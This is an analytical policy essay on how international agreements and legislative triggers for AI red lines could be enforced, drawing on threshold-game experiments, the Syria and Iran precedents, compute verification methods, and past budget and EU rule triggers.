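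Silja Vöneky, a law professor at Freiburg, says in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that lawyers can write fairly watertight rules once politicians have chosen a goal or a red line, but that the political will is missing. She cites as a model the Antarctic Treaty, whose parties share one aim and accept unannounced inspections of their research stations. She also argues that states already have a human rights duty to reduce massive risks even when the probability is low or unknown. A writer at Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, would build on China's proposal and create a treaty organisation to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

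Treaties are slow even when the parties are willing. The Council of Europe opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, and two years later it still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force, according to El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*. At the current pace of AI progress, a test written into a treaty could be useless within two years. Negotiators could put the ban in the treaty and the test in an annex that the parties can update. Similarly, parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals can tighten its existing limits without ratifying the treaty again.

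## Whether states would enforce a red line

Even if the parties to a treaty keep its test up to date, they must still act when one of them breaks the rule. Punishing a violator has disadvantages for the government that does it, and every government would rather another one did. How often they must decide whether to punish depends on how tempting it is to go slightly past the limit, which depends partly on whether anyone knows where the danger starts.

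### Known and unknown danger points

Suppose two countries are developing AI, and each further step is worth $1 billion to the country that takes it. If their combined steps reach some danger point, a catastrophe costs each country $20 billion. These figures are invented.

If both countries know that the next step would reach the danger point, a country that took it would gain $1 billion and lose $20 billion. Each country's restraint determines whether the danger point is reached, so neither needs a treaty to make it stop.

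If the danger point is equally likely to be any of the next 30 steps, one more step adds a 1 in 30 chance of catastrophe. That risk costs the country taking the step $0.67 billion on average, leaving it with a net gain of $0.33 billion. The other country bears the same average cost, but the first has no reason to count it.

| Steps that might be the danger point | Risk added by one step | Average result for the country taking it | Average result for both together |
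|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (known) | 100% | −$19 billion | −$39 billion |
| 10 | 10% | −$1 billion | −$3 billion |
| 30 | 3.3% | +$0.33 billion | −$0.33 billion |

If the damage appears only at the end, the two countries in the last row will take all 30 steps, earn $15 billion each and then lose $20 billion each. They do better if a catastrophe would be obvious at once, because each safe step then rules out one possible danger point. After 10 safe steps, 20 possible danger points remain. The country taking the next step would expect to lose as much as it gained, so both can stop. By then they have taken a one in three risk of catastrophe to earn $5 billion each.

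With ten countries, the same step would cost them $6.7 billion in total, and the country taking it would still bear only a tenth of that. Even when countries know where the danger point is, they may still cross it, because a country that expects its rival to cross anyway loses nothing more by crossing first.

### The threshold experiments

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this reasoning on students, with climate change in mind, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (PNAS, 2012). Groups still cooperated when they did not know how much damage crossing a threshold would do, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

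Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how uncertain the threshold was. They recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips representing emissions cuts. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought earned every member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15.

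When the threshold was fixed at 150 chips, each student in a group that split the purchase equally would buy 15 chips and leave with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each would leave with €16. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. When the threshold was uncertain, the computer drew it at random at the end.

A player who leaves out one expensive chip saves 95 cents, because the chip costs €1 and pays back 5 cents. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, and the other players are buying their share of the chips needed to reach the top of that range. Leaving out one chip then raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/*W*. Buying the chip is worthwhile only if 15/*W* is at least 0.95, so the range can be no wider than 15.8 chips.

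| Threshold | Width of range | Groups, out of 10, certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 (the other 6 had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 | 18% |

The collapse came when the range was between 10 and 20 wide, as the theory had predicted. The students' promises also became less reliable, and in the widest range fewer than one in five players kept their pledge.

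People may learn more about where a real threshold lies as they approach it. To test whether this helps, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game and unexpectedly gave some groups better information about the threshold halfway through. Narrowing its possible range to within 30% of the midpoint had no effect. Narrowing it to within 10% more than doubled the chance of avoiding catastrophe compared with groups that received no warning, though many groups still failed.

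Hurlstone, White and Newell reported a newer experiment, with 750 players, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. They found no significant effect of uncertainty when safety required about half of the players' money, but they did find one when it required about three-quarters. Doubt may therefore undermine restraint only when restraint demands a large sacrifice. Other groups learned halfway through that the threshold was closer than they had thought. They contributed much more from then on, but the warning may have come too late to keep them from crossing the new threshold.

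### From poker chips to AI

The same basic incentive applies to AI. Nobody knows at what level of ability an AI system would escape control, and estimates differ by far more than 10%. A government that holds back gives up a definite benefit to avoid a small and disputed increase in risk. Judging by the experiments, summit pledges made under those conditions deserve little trust.

In some respects, cooperation is harder on AI than on the climate. The students knew the range in which the danger point lay, but AI researchers disagree about whether one exists and what quantity would measure the distance to it. The studies reviewed in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* disagree about whether cooperation is harder when the odds are completely unknown than when they are known. Governments can also hide training runs, whereas the computer in the game counted every chip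 accurately. A leading country may think that being first will protect it, which had no equivalent in the game.

Other differences are more encouraging. Two countries dominate frontier AI, and two can bargain more easily than ten. Unlike the students, they can also change the payoffs. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that when the threshold is known "nature herself enforces an agreement". Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is unknown, the parties need penalties of their own, and cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the agreement.

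A red line can serve this purpose without marking the real danger point. States set a definite limit below the range where danger might begin and attach a penalty to crossing it. In the two-country game with 30 possible danger points, a guaranteed penalty of more than $0.33 billion per step would be enough to stop both countries. But a country must guess whether other governments will impose the penalty, whereas the students could rely on the €15 loss because the computer imposed it.

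### Syria in 2013

In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that the United States would consider it a red line if it saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria's civil war. He said this would change his calculus, but he did not say how many weapons counted or how he would respond.

In June 2013 the US government concluded that President Bashar al-Assad's forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. It promised the rebels more support. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American count, though other counts were lower. Obama decided to launch air strikes. Britain's parliament then voted against taking part, and on 31 August he asked Congress for approval that he said he did not legally need.

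Congress looked likely to refuse to authorize strikes on Syria, but it never held the decisive vote because Russia and the United States agreed on a different response. Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and by June 2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

Critics think Obama broke his word on Syria. His defenders reply that the threat of strikes removed most of the chemical stockpile, which strikes themselves could not have destroyed. I find the defence persuasive for 2013 but weaker for later years. Syria had not declared everything, and a sarin attack in April 2017 killed more than 80 people. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which a country may keep for industry but not use as a weapon.

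In its resolution on the disarmament deal, the Security Council had promised measures if Syria did not comply, but it needed a new vote to adopt them. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate that November. Enforcement depended instead on who was US president. President Trump fired missiles at a Syrian air base within three days of the April attack, without asking Congress or the Council.

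Some critics also blame the 2013 retreat for later aggression, such as Russia's seizure of Crimea, but this is difficult to test. The political scientist Daryl Press studied how governments judged their opponents in crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War, and found that they paid more attention to an opponent's present power and interests than to its record of keeping promises. If he is right, failing to enforce one AI red line would not make all the others worthless. But a threat that is plainly not in a country's interest to carry out would deter nobody, even if that country had kept its past promises.

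### The snapback

The Security Council took more care over enforcement in July 2015. It unanimously endorsed a deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions, and the American delegate described a "snap-back" that would restore the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

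Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025) explains how UN sanctions could return under the Iran nuclear deal. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. A permanent member's veto normally stops the Council from acting, but here the Council had to act to keep the relief, so a veto could only help bring the sanctions back.

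France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025 that Iran had broken its commitments. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief failed, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, an attempt to extend the relief failed by the same count (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

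The resolution fell five votes short, so nobody needed to veto it. The design still decided the outcome, because under the usual procedure the Europeans would have had to propose new sanctions, which Russia or China could have vetoed even with nine votes in favour.

Russia and China deny that the sanctions came back. Russia argued that the Europeans had themselves violated the resolution and had no legal grounds to use the mechanism. China blamed the United States, which left the deal in 2018. The British delegate answered that the resolution requires only a notice from a participant that believes there has been a serious breach. An earlier attempt had failed over who counts as a participant. In August 2020 the United States tried to start the process, and nearly all the Council's members replied that it had given up that right by leaving the deal.

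The dispute has moved to monitoring. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that in June 2026 the Council had to vote on whether to hold a meeting about the sanctions committee. On 17 September Russia and China ended the mandate of the expert panel meant to track violations, again arguing that the UN measures had lapsed (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The panel had never started work because the two countries had rejected all eight proposed experts. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) adds that the committee has no chair and cannot act.

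Russia had also used its veto to end the expert panel on North Korea in March 2024, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports. Willing states could replace the Iranian panel with a monitoring team outside the Council, as they did for North Korea, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

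The snapback also did little to solve the underlying problem. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before the Europeans gave notice, and UN inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since the strikes. A new war began in 2026.

### What made the difference

| | Syria, 2013 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "A whole bunch" of chemical weapons | "Significant non-performance" |
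| Who could declare it met | The US president | Any participant in the deal |
| Response | Not stated | Earlier UN sanctions, already written |
| Default | Nothing happens | The sanctions return |
| Who could prevent the response | The president, or in practice Congress | Nine Council members, if no permanent member vetoed |

Neither trigger was precise, so better wording does not explain the difference. Obama had to find support before acting, whereas action against Iran would go ahead unless its friends found support to stop it. Several countries could declare the breach, so one leader's hesitation could not protect Iran. The Europeans also had to act before the resolution expired in October 2025, and such a deadline makes a decision harder to put off.

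States could copy this for AI if they had restrictions to restore. Suppose the United States eased its controls on selling advanced chips to China in exchange for a verified limit on training. The old controls would return automatically 30 days after a notice of breach, unless both sides agreed to keep the eased rules. China could protect itself against an American breach by suspending its controls on rare-earth exports on the same terms. Each government would find this easier than promising a new punishment, because the restrictions already exist and its industries have adapted to them.

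However, any party could restore the controls in bad faith, as Iran's supporters accuse the Europeans of doing. Requiring an independent technical finding before the 30 days begin would reduce this danger, but it would also let whoever appoints the experts block the process. The 2015 resolution protected the sanctions from a veto but let the Iranian panel's mandate expire unless the Council renewed it. An AI agreement should instead continue its inspectors' mandate unless the parties vote to end it, with a similar rule for appointments so that unfilled posts can't stop the work.

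An agreement can settle what the law requires, but it cannot ensure that states comply. The United Kingdom insists that the sanctions on Iran bind every UN member, and it accuses Russia of helping Iran evade them.

### Checking compliance

A breach can be penalized only if someone detects it, so the penalty needed to deter one rises as detection becomes less likely. In the two-country game, a penalty of $0.33 billion per step is enough if the other side always notices a breach. It must be $0.67 billion if the other side notices half the time, and $3.3 billion if it notices one time in ten.

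The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign proposes that national governments license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would develop common audits and independently check compliance. The campaign points out that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles. Syria, however, kept undeclared chemical weapons after joining the convention, and anyone designing a similar system for AI should worry about such concealment.

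Large training runs are hard to hide. Ten thousand H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment, and a power company can measure the demand. A country could more easily hide 1,000 chips, but they would need about nine years to perform 10^26 operations. Small clusters will become more useful as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed keeps halving every eight months, as in the earlier example, then a little over two years from now 1,000 chips could do the training that takes 10,000 today.

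Inspectors would therefore also want to know where the chips are. Few companies make the most advanced ones, so the parties could register each chip at the factory and later visit data centres to check that none are missing. Any register would initially leave out the millions of chips that companies have already sold.

Inspectors who find a chip can't tell from that alone what it is being used for, because the same data centre can train a new model or run an old one. To make training checkable, the developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would then pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and check that it produces the copy saved at the end. If a developer had falsified a tenth of the record, rerunning 30 randomly chosen intervals would expose it about 96% of the time. But the rerun requires the model's weights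 and training data, which companies and governments guard closely. The parties would need a facility that both trust, where inspectors could check the results without taking any of this material away.

A red line on behaviour, such as the self-copying clause, needs shared tests as well. The parties would have to agree on a procedure, let each other's experts observe the tests, and confirm that the model in use is the one that passed. A digital fingerprint of the weights could confirm this, but the developer would need a new fingerprint, and perhaps a new test, after every update.

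Red lines on how AI is used are the hardest to check, because officers could keep humans in charge of military decisions during an inspection and change the software the next day.

In July 2025, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six. However, many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced a determined attacker, and the team warned that, without safeguards, governments could abuse the monitoring. The United States and China have announced an exchange of testing methods, which is much less than letting inspectors into each other's data centres.

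Inspections also need to be continuous. France complained in September 2025 that inspectors had lost "continuity of knowledge" about large parts of Iran's nuclear programme because of Iran's restrictions, so they could no longer account for what Iran had made in their absence. The same gap would matter more for AI, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s can pass 10^26 operations in about 33 days, and somebody can then copy the finished model onto a few disks. An AI agreement could treat any unexplained loss of monitoring for more than a few days as a breach in itself, so that a country gains nothing by shutting inspectors out.

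### Small steps

A country that wants to avoid punishment can stop just short of a red line, or cross it by amounts too small to provoke a response. In Syria, the small sarin attacks of early 2013 did not bring air strikes, and after Assad gave up his declared stockpile, he continued gas attacks with chlorine.

Iran exceeded the deal's 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment in stages, reaching about 4.5% in 2019, then 20% and 60% in 2021. By the time inspectors lost access, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which NDTV describes as a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. The Europeans did not use the snapback until six years after the first breach. They had reason to wait, since restoring every sanction over the move to 4.5% might have ended the deal. But most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done at low enrichment levels, so the early steps mattered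 more than they seemed to.

An enforcer that weighs each small breach separately may never act, even when the total harm would justify it. Suppose punishing a breach costs $10 billion and each breach does $2 billion of harm. No single breach is worth punishing, but six do $12 billion of harm. The enforcer should compare the cost of acting with the harm it expects from the whole series, even though the other side will argue each time that this breach is the last.

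There are many ways to cross an AI red line in small steps. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under a limit of 10^26, then train it further in a second run of the same size and call that a different project. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all the computation that went into a model, including the computation used for earlier models it was built from. Distillation makes this harder, because a new model can learn from an old one's answers without using its weights.

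Testing rules have the same weakness. If a developer must retest only after an update that improves a model by 20% or more, seven updates of 19% each would make the model 3.4 times as capable without a test. If improvement were instead measured from the last version that passed, the second update would require a test.

Penalties can also increase in steps. A minor breach, such as a late report or a run slightly over the limit, could automatically bring extra inspections and a public notice. A second minor breach within a year could suspend some chip deliveries, and a large or hidden breach could restore all the suspended controls. The Europeans could not have answered Iran's enrichment of uranium to 4.5% with a proportionate share of the UN sanctions, because the snapback restored all of them or none. Governments would have little reason to block a small automatic penalty, and a country testing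 the limit would learn early that others were monitoring it.

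## Whether a legislature can hold itself to a trigger

The members who voted for a trigger, or their successors, can repeal it on the day it would start to hurt. Nobody can punish a parliament for doing this, whereas states can punish one another for crossing a red line. Economists and political theorists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI, and legislatures have used triggers for budgets, doctors' fees and abortion often enough to give some idea of which ones last.

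### Why the plan changes

A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce in advance but not the best one to carry out when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard account. In one of its examples, a government wants no houses built on a flood plain, so it plans to build no levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, levees are worth their cost, and the government builds them. People foresee this, so they build the houses. The government ends up paying for levees to protect houses it didn't want, although its choice at each step was sensible.

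The algebra is short. Let *x* be what people do early on, and let *D* be the effect on public welfare of a small change in the later policy when *x* is already fixed. A government that waits and then chooses will stop adjusting the policy when *D* = 0. A government choosing in advance would also count the effect of the expected policy on *x*. If *E* is how much *x* changes and *V* is what that change is worth, the best plan satisfies:

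*D* + *E* × *V* = 0

The two policies are the same only if *E* or *V* is zero, meaning that people ignore the future policy or that their early decisions don't matter. Fischer (1988) recalls in a survey of monetary policy that the case for binding rules looked weak until this argument appeared in 1977, because a government not bound by a rule could always choose whatever the rule would have required.

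An AI developer is in the same position as the house builder. Suppose, with invented figures, that it can spend $1 billion on safeguards before it trains a model. Without them, the model will cross a legal threshold that triggers a one-year halt, which would cost the developer $10 billion and the public $20 billion in lost services. Leaving the model on sale without safeguards would expose the public to $8 billion of expected harm. A developer that expects the halt buys the safeguards, and the halt never happens. But once a model without safeguards exists and customers rely on it, a halt costs the public $20 billion to avoid $8 billion of harm, so officials have good reason to waive it. A developer that foresees the waiver doesn't buy the safeguards.

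The developer compares the $1 billion cost of preparing with the $10 billion cost of a halt multiplied by its probability, so it will prepare if the chance of a halt is above 10%. A trigger that officials would usually waive can therefore still change what companies do, provided the response would cost them far more than preparing for it. But there must be some chance of enforcement, and Kydland and Prescott saw no mechanism that would make later policymakers consider how their choices had shaped earlier expectations.

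### Who ties whom to the mast

The political theorist Jon Elster argues in *Ulysses Revisited* that people are sometimes better off with fewer options. His example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Ulysses expects his own judgement to fail, whereas Kydland and Prescott's officials judge correctly at every moment and still do worse than they could. Officials deciding whether to switch off a popular model might have either problem, since a waiver could be a sound response to the harm a shutdown would cause, or it could be a failure of nerve.

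Elster later became more sceptical about applying the story to politics. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he repeats a remark by his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, that politicians only ever want to tie other people's hands. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears.

An AI trigger could easily bind people other than those who enact it. A Democratic Congress taking office in January 2027 would be writing laws for the Trump administration to carry out, so the choice between "the secretary may" and "the secretary shall" would partly determine how far one party can constrain the other. Such a constraint can last longer than a promise to oneself, because the people it restrains can't remove it without help from those who wanted it.

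### When a commitment survives

Overriding a trigger usually requires several people or bodies to agree. The trigger survives if at least one of those whose agreement is needed would lose more politically from the override than they would gain at that moment. They might gain restored services, a grateful industry or a lead over a rival, but face blame, lost votes, a lawsuit or the loss of weeks of legislative time.

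A law can make its trigger harder to override in several ways. The most familiar is to have the restriction take effect without a vote, so that someone has to remove it in public. If the restriction needed an order, officials could override the trigger by not issuing one. If an outside body declares that the trigger has been met, officials can't pretend otherwise and have to defend the waiver. A right to sue lets people who gain nothing from an override take the question to court.

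The fourth is an escape clause that is hard to use. A law with no exit is more likely to be repealed outright when it becomes painful, so a restricted exit can be safer. The UK included one when it gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can take that control back in "extreme economic circumstances", but its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used the power.

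A trigger is also less likely to last the more often it is tested. If there is a 5% chance of an override each time, the trigger has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 tests. An AI capability threshold might be tested with every major release, and the leading developers make several a year.

### What the law allows

A legislature generally cannot stop its successors from repealing an ordinary law. The US Supreme Court accepted this principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), and it is also basic to the British constitution. A constitution can bind a later majority, but amending one to include an AI threshold would be slow, and the threshold would soon be out of date. Contracts offer a partial way round. Congress was free to change its banking rules, but in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promises to savings banks when the rules changed.

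American courts have long allowed Congress to pass laws that take effect when the executive branch later makes a specified finding. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff act that told the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from any country whose own tariffs he found unequal and unreasonable. The Court reasoned that Congress had made the policy and the president only had to "ascertain and declare the event" that brought it into effect. *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) went further and let the president adjust tariff rates, because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court still applied that test in 2025. A statute that barred the sale of any model the commerce secretary found able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would almost certainly pass that test.

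Congress has less freedom to choose who makes the finding. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985, discussed below, required the comptroller general, who heads the congressional audit office, to determine the spending cuts that the president then had to order. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Bowsher v. Synar* in July 1986 because Congress can remove the comptroller general, and an officer answerable to Congress may not execute the laws.

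The same reasoning would stop Congress from giving an AI shutdown decision to its own auditors. A private evaluator can advise an agency but cannot make the decision for it. Nor can Congress rely on a regulator that the president cannot dismiss, because the Supreme Court has narrowed protections against dismissal since 2020. A judge is the most independent federal official left who could declare that a trigger has been met, which is a point in favour of the draft bill that Anthropic supports. State officials are also independent of the president but have less expertise.

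Rights to sue also have limits. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts will usually not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If a statute only says that a secretary "may" order a shutdown, a citizen who thinks the secretary should have done so will probably lose. Changing "may" to "shall" and setting a deadline would give a court something to enforce. The person suing would still have to show a concrete injury, which is difficult before an accident, so it would help if the statute authorized someone with a stronger claim to sue, such as a state attorney general.

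### Three triggers that gave way

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a limit on the US federal deficit that would fall each year to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by more than $10 billion, automatic cuts would make up the difference. The act also provided that, if a court removed the comptroller general from the process, the cuts would need a vote of Congress. *Bowsher* did remove the comptroller general, so no cuts would happen unless Congress voted for them. In 1987 Congress made the cuts automatic again, gave the president's own budget office responsibility for the finding that triggered them, and raised the deficit limits.

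| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $172 billion | | $221 billion |
| 1987 | $144 billion | | $150 billion |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion | $155 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion | $153 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion | $221 billion |
| 1991 | $0 | $64 billion | $269 billion |

The cuts depended on the forecast deficit rather than the actual one, so an optimistic forecast was enough to avoid them, and the office making the forecast worked for a president who did not want them. By the autumn of 1990, a faltering economy had pushed the deficit too far above its target for an optimistic forecast to hide. The law would have required cuts of more than $80 billion in a single year, so Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the deficit targets with limits on spending.

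The Medicare case is a more serious warning, because its default was sound. A 1997 law tied the fees that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, paid to doctors to a target for total spending on their services. If spending exceeded the target, fees would fall automatically. This happened once, in 2002, when fees fell by about 5%. Between 2003 and 2014 Congress passed 17 laws to postpone or cancel later cuts. Most of these laws still counted the overspending against the target, so the next scheduled cut grew, reaching 21% by 2015. The House voted 392 to 37 to abolish the formula that March, and the Senate voted 92 to 8 to do the same in April.

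Legislators had to vote publicly for each of the 17 overrides, but almost none of them minded. Doctors and elderly patients would have noticed the cut at once, while the cost of cancelling it was spread thinly across taxpayers. The formula also failed the flood-plain test, because the threat of a cut could not change anyone's behaviour in advance. The formula cut every doctor's fees according to total spending by all doctors, so a doctor who ordered fewer tests gained nothing. Legislators therefore had little reason to carry out the threat.

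EU governments had promised to keep their deficits below 3% of national income, with fines for euro countries that persistently broke the limit. France and Germany both exceeded it in 2002 and 2003. The European Commission recommended moving them to the last stage before fines, but that step needed a vote of finance ministers. On 25 November 2003 the ministers declined to adopt the recommendations and suspended the procedure. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension. The court could not make the ministers adopt the recommendations, and in 2005 governments loosened the rules.

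In 2011 EU governments reversed the default, so that a sanction proposed by the Commission would stand unless a qualified majority of ministers opposed it. In 2016 ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough about their deficits, and the Commission then proposed fines of zero. Under the new rule, the Commission instead of the Council could protect a government by being lenient.

### Two that took effect

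In August 2011 Congress created a committee of 12 members to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years, and provided for automatic cuts if it failed. Half of the cuts would come from defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and much of the rest from domestic programmes that Democrats wanted to protect. The idea was that neither party would let the cuts happen. The committee failed to agree that November. Congress delayed the cuts by two months, and on 1 March 2013 President Obama ordered $85 billion of them.

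Both parties disliked the cuts, but Democrats wanted to replace part of them with tax rises and Republicans refused. Each party preferred the cuts to the other's alternative, and Obama had threatened to veto any bill that simply cancelled them. Overriding the cuts therefore required a compromise, whereas lawmakers had already agreed on what they wanted when they passed Medicare's overrides. Where the parties did agree, Congress overrode the trigger quickly. In April 2013, when unpaid leave for air traffic controllers began to delay flights, both chambers passed a fix within a week. Congress also raised the spending limits four times between 2013 and 2019.

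The other case concerns abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* on 24 June 2022, 13 states had passed laws to ban most abortions if it did so. South Dakota passed its law in 2005. Some bans took effect at once, some after 30 days, and others once an official had certified the ruling, which Missouri's attorney general did the same day. By 25 August, 10 of the 13 laws were in force, and state judges had blocked the other three, in North Dakota, Utah and Wyoming.

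This doesn't show that triggers bind legislatures well. In nearly all these states the majority in 2022 still wanted the ban, so it had no reason to override it and the commitment was never tested. The laws did bind other people, which is close to what Seip meant. Kentucky's Democratic governor, Andy Beshear, had criticised his state's 2019 ban, which a Republican predecessor had signed, but the ban needed no certificate to take effect, so he couldn't block it by refusing to sign one.

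| Trigger | Default if nobody voted | Who wanted an override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deficit targets, 1985 | Cuts, except after *Bowsher* | Congress and the president | Targets raised in 1987, dropped in 1990 |
| Medicare fees, 1997 | Fee cuts | Nearly everyone | One cut, 17 overrides, repeal in 2015 |
| EU deficit rules, 2003 | No sanction | France, Germany and their allies | Procedure put on hold |
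| US budget cuts, 2011 | Cuts | Each party, on its own terms | Took effect two months late, then eased |
| State abortion bans | Ban | A minority | 10 of 13 in force within two months |

The default was necessary in the two cases that took effect, but Medicare had the same kind of default and it failed. The difference was that in the two cases, someone with the power to block an override preferred the default to the alternative on offer. A drafter can't guarantee that such a person will exist, but a law can at least require an override to have the agreement of several people who don't all want it for the same reason.

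### Europe's postponed duties

The EU ran into this problem with the AI Act in 2026. The act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Because these triggers were dates, nobody could dispute whether they had been met. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal in May 2026 and intended to adopt it before the August date, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved the final text on 29 June (EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the earlier of the two deadlines.

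The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The original act took 39 months to write, and postponing part of it took just over eight.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give a reasonable justification for the delay: the technical standards explaining how companies should comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Enforcing duties before anyone had explained them would have been costly, and careful companies would have borne most of the cost. However, many of the governments that approved the delay had themselves been late in setting up those authorities. Slow preparation becomes an argument for postponing a trigger when the people who must prepare for it can also vote on postponing it.

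Competition played some part, although it is hard to measure how much. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presents the changes as part of a programme to strengthen European competitiveness, and estimates that the whole package will save €297 million to €433 million. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". That is a weak justification for a change that leaves people without these protections for another year or more.

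The Commission wanted the duties to apply some months after it decided that standards and guidance were available, with final dates as a backstop. Lawmakers dropped the condition and kept the final dates. Their version is simpler and does not leave the Commission to judge its own preparations, but it gives up the chance of an earlier start.

The delay will also last longer than 16 months for some products. A grace period exempts any type of system already on the market when the duties begin, until its design changes significantly. A hiring tool that first goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 may therefore never have to comply.

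This does not look like a general retreat. The same regulation banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it left in place the rules for general-purpose models, including the Commission's power to restrict a dangerous one. The duties that lawmakers postponed are costly and detailed, and they fall on thousands of companies. Fewer companies would lobby against a rule for a handful of frontier developers, though they would be much richer.

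### Competition with China and the bills' defaults

The strongest pressure on an American trigger would probably be the fear of falling behind China, which would affect the president, both parties and the industry at the same time. If an override needs three bodies to agree and each has an independent 30% chance of wanting it, all three will want it about 3% of the time. If the same fear moves all three together, the chance is close to 30%, and requiring all three to agree adds very little protection. Medicare's formula failed this way because its opponents sat in both parties and both chambers.

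An escape clause can address the fear of falling behind a foreign rival while keeping the rule. Officials could suspend a halt if tests showed that a foreign developer was running a similarly capable model without similar limits. They would have to publish the tests, and the suspension would lapse after, say, 60 days unless Congress extended it. Officials would be tempted to exaggerate the rival's progress. Outsiders could check some of their claims, because several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights and anyone with enough computing power can examine them. Models that Chinese laboratories keep private would be harder to assess.

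The proposals discussed earlier differ greatly in what a retreat would take.

| Law or proposal | If officials do nothing | What a retreat would take |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The model keeps running | Silence from the secretary |
| Anthropic-backed draft | The model keeps running | Silence from the Commerce Department |
| California's November report | The developer must act, and the state may step in | Silence from state officials if the developer fails to act |
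| State incident-reporting laws | Developers must still report | A new state law, or a federal law that overrides it |
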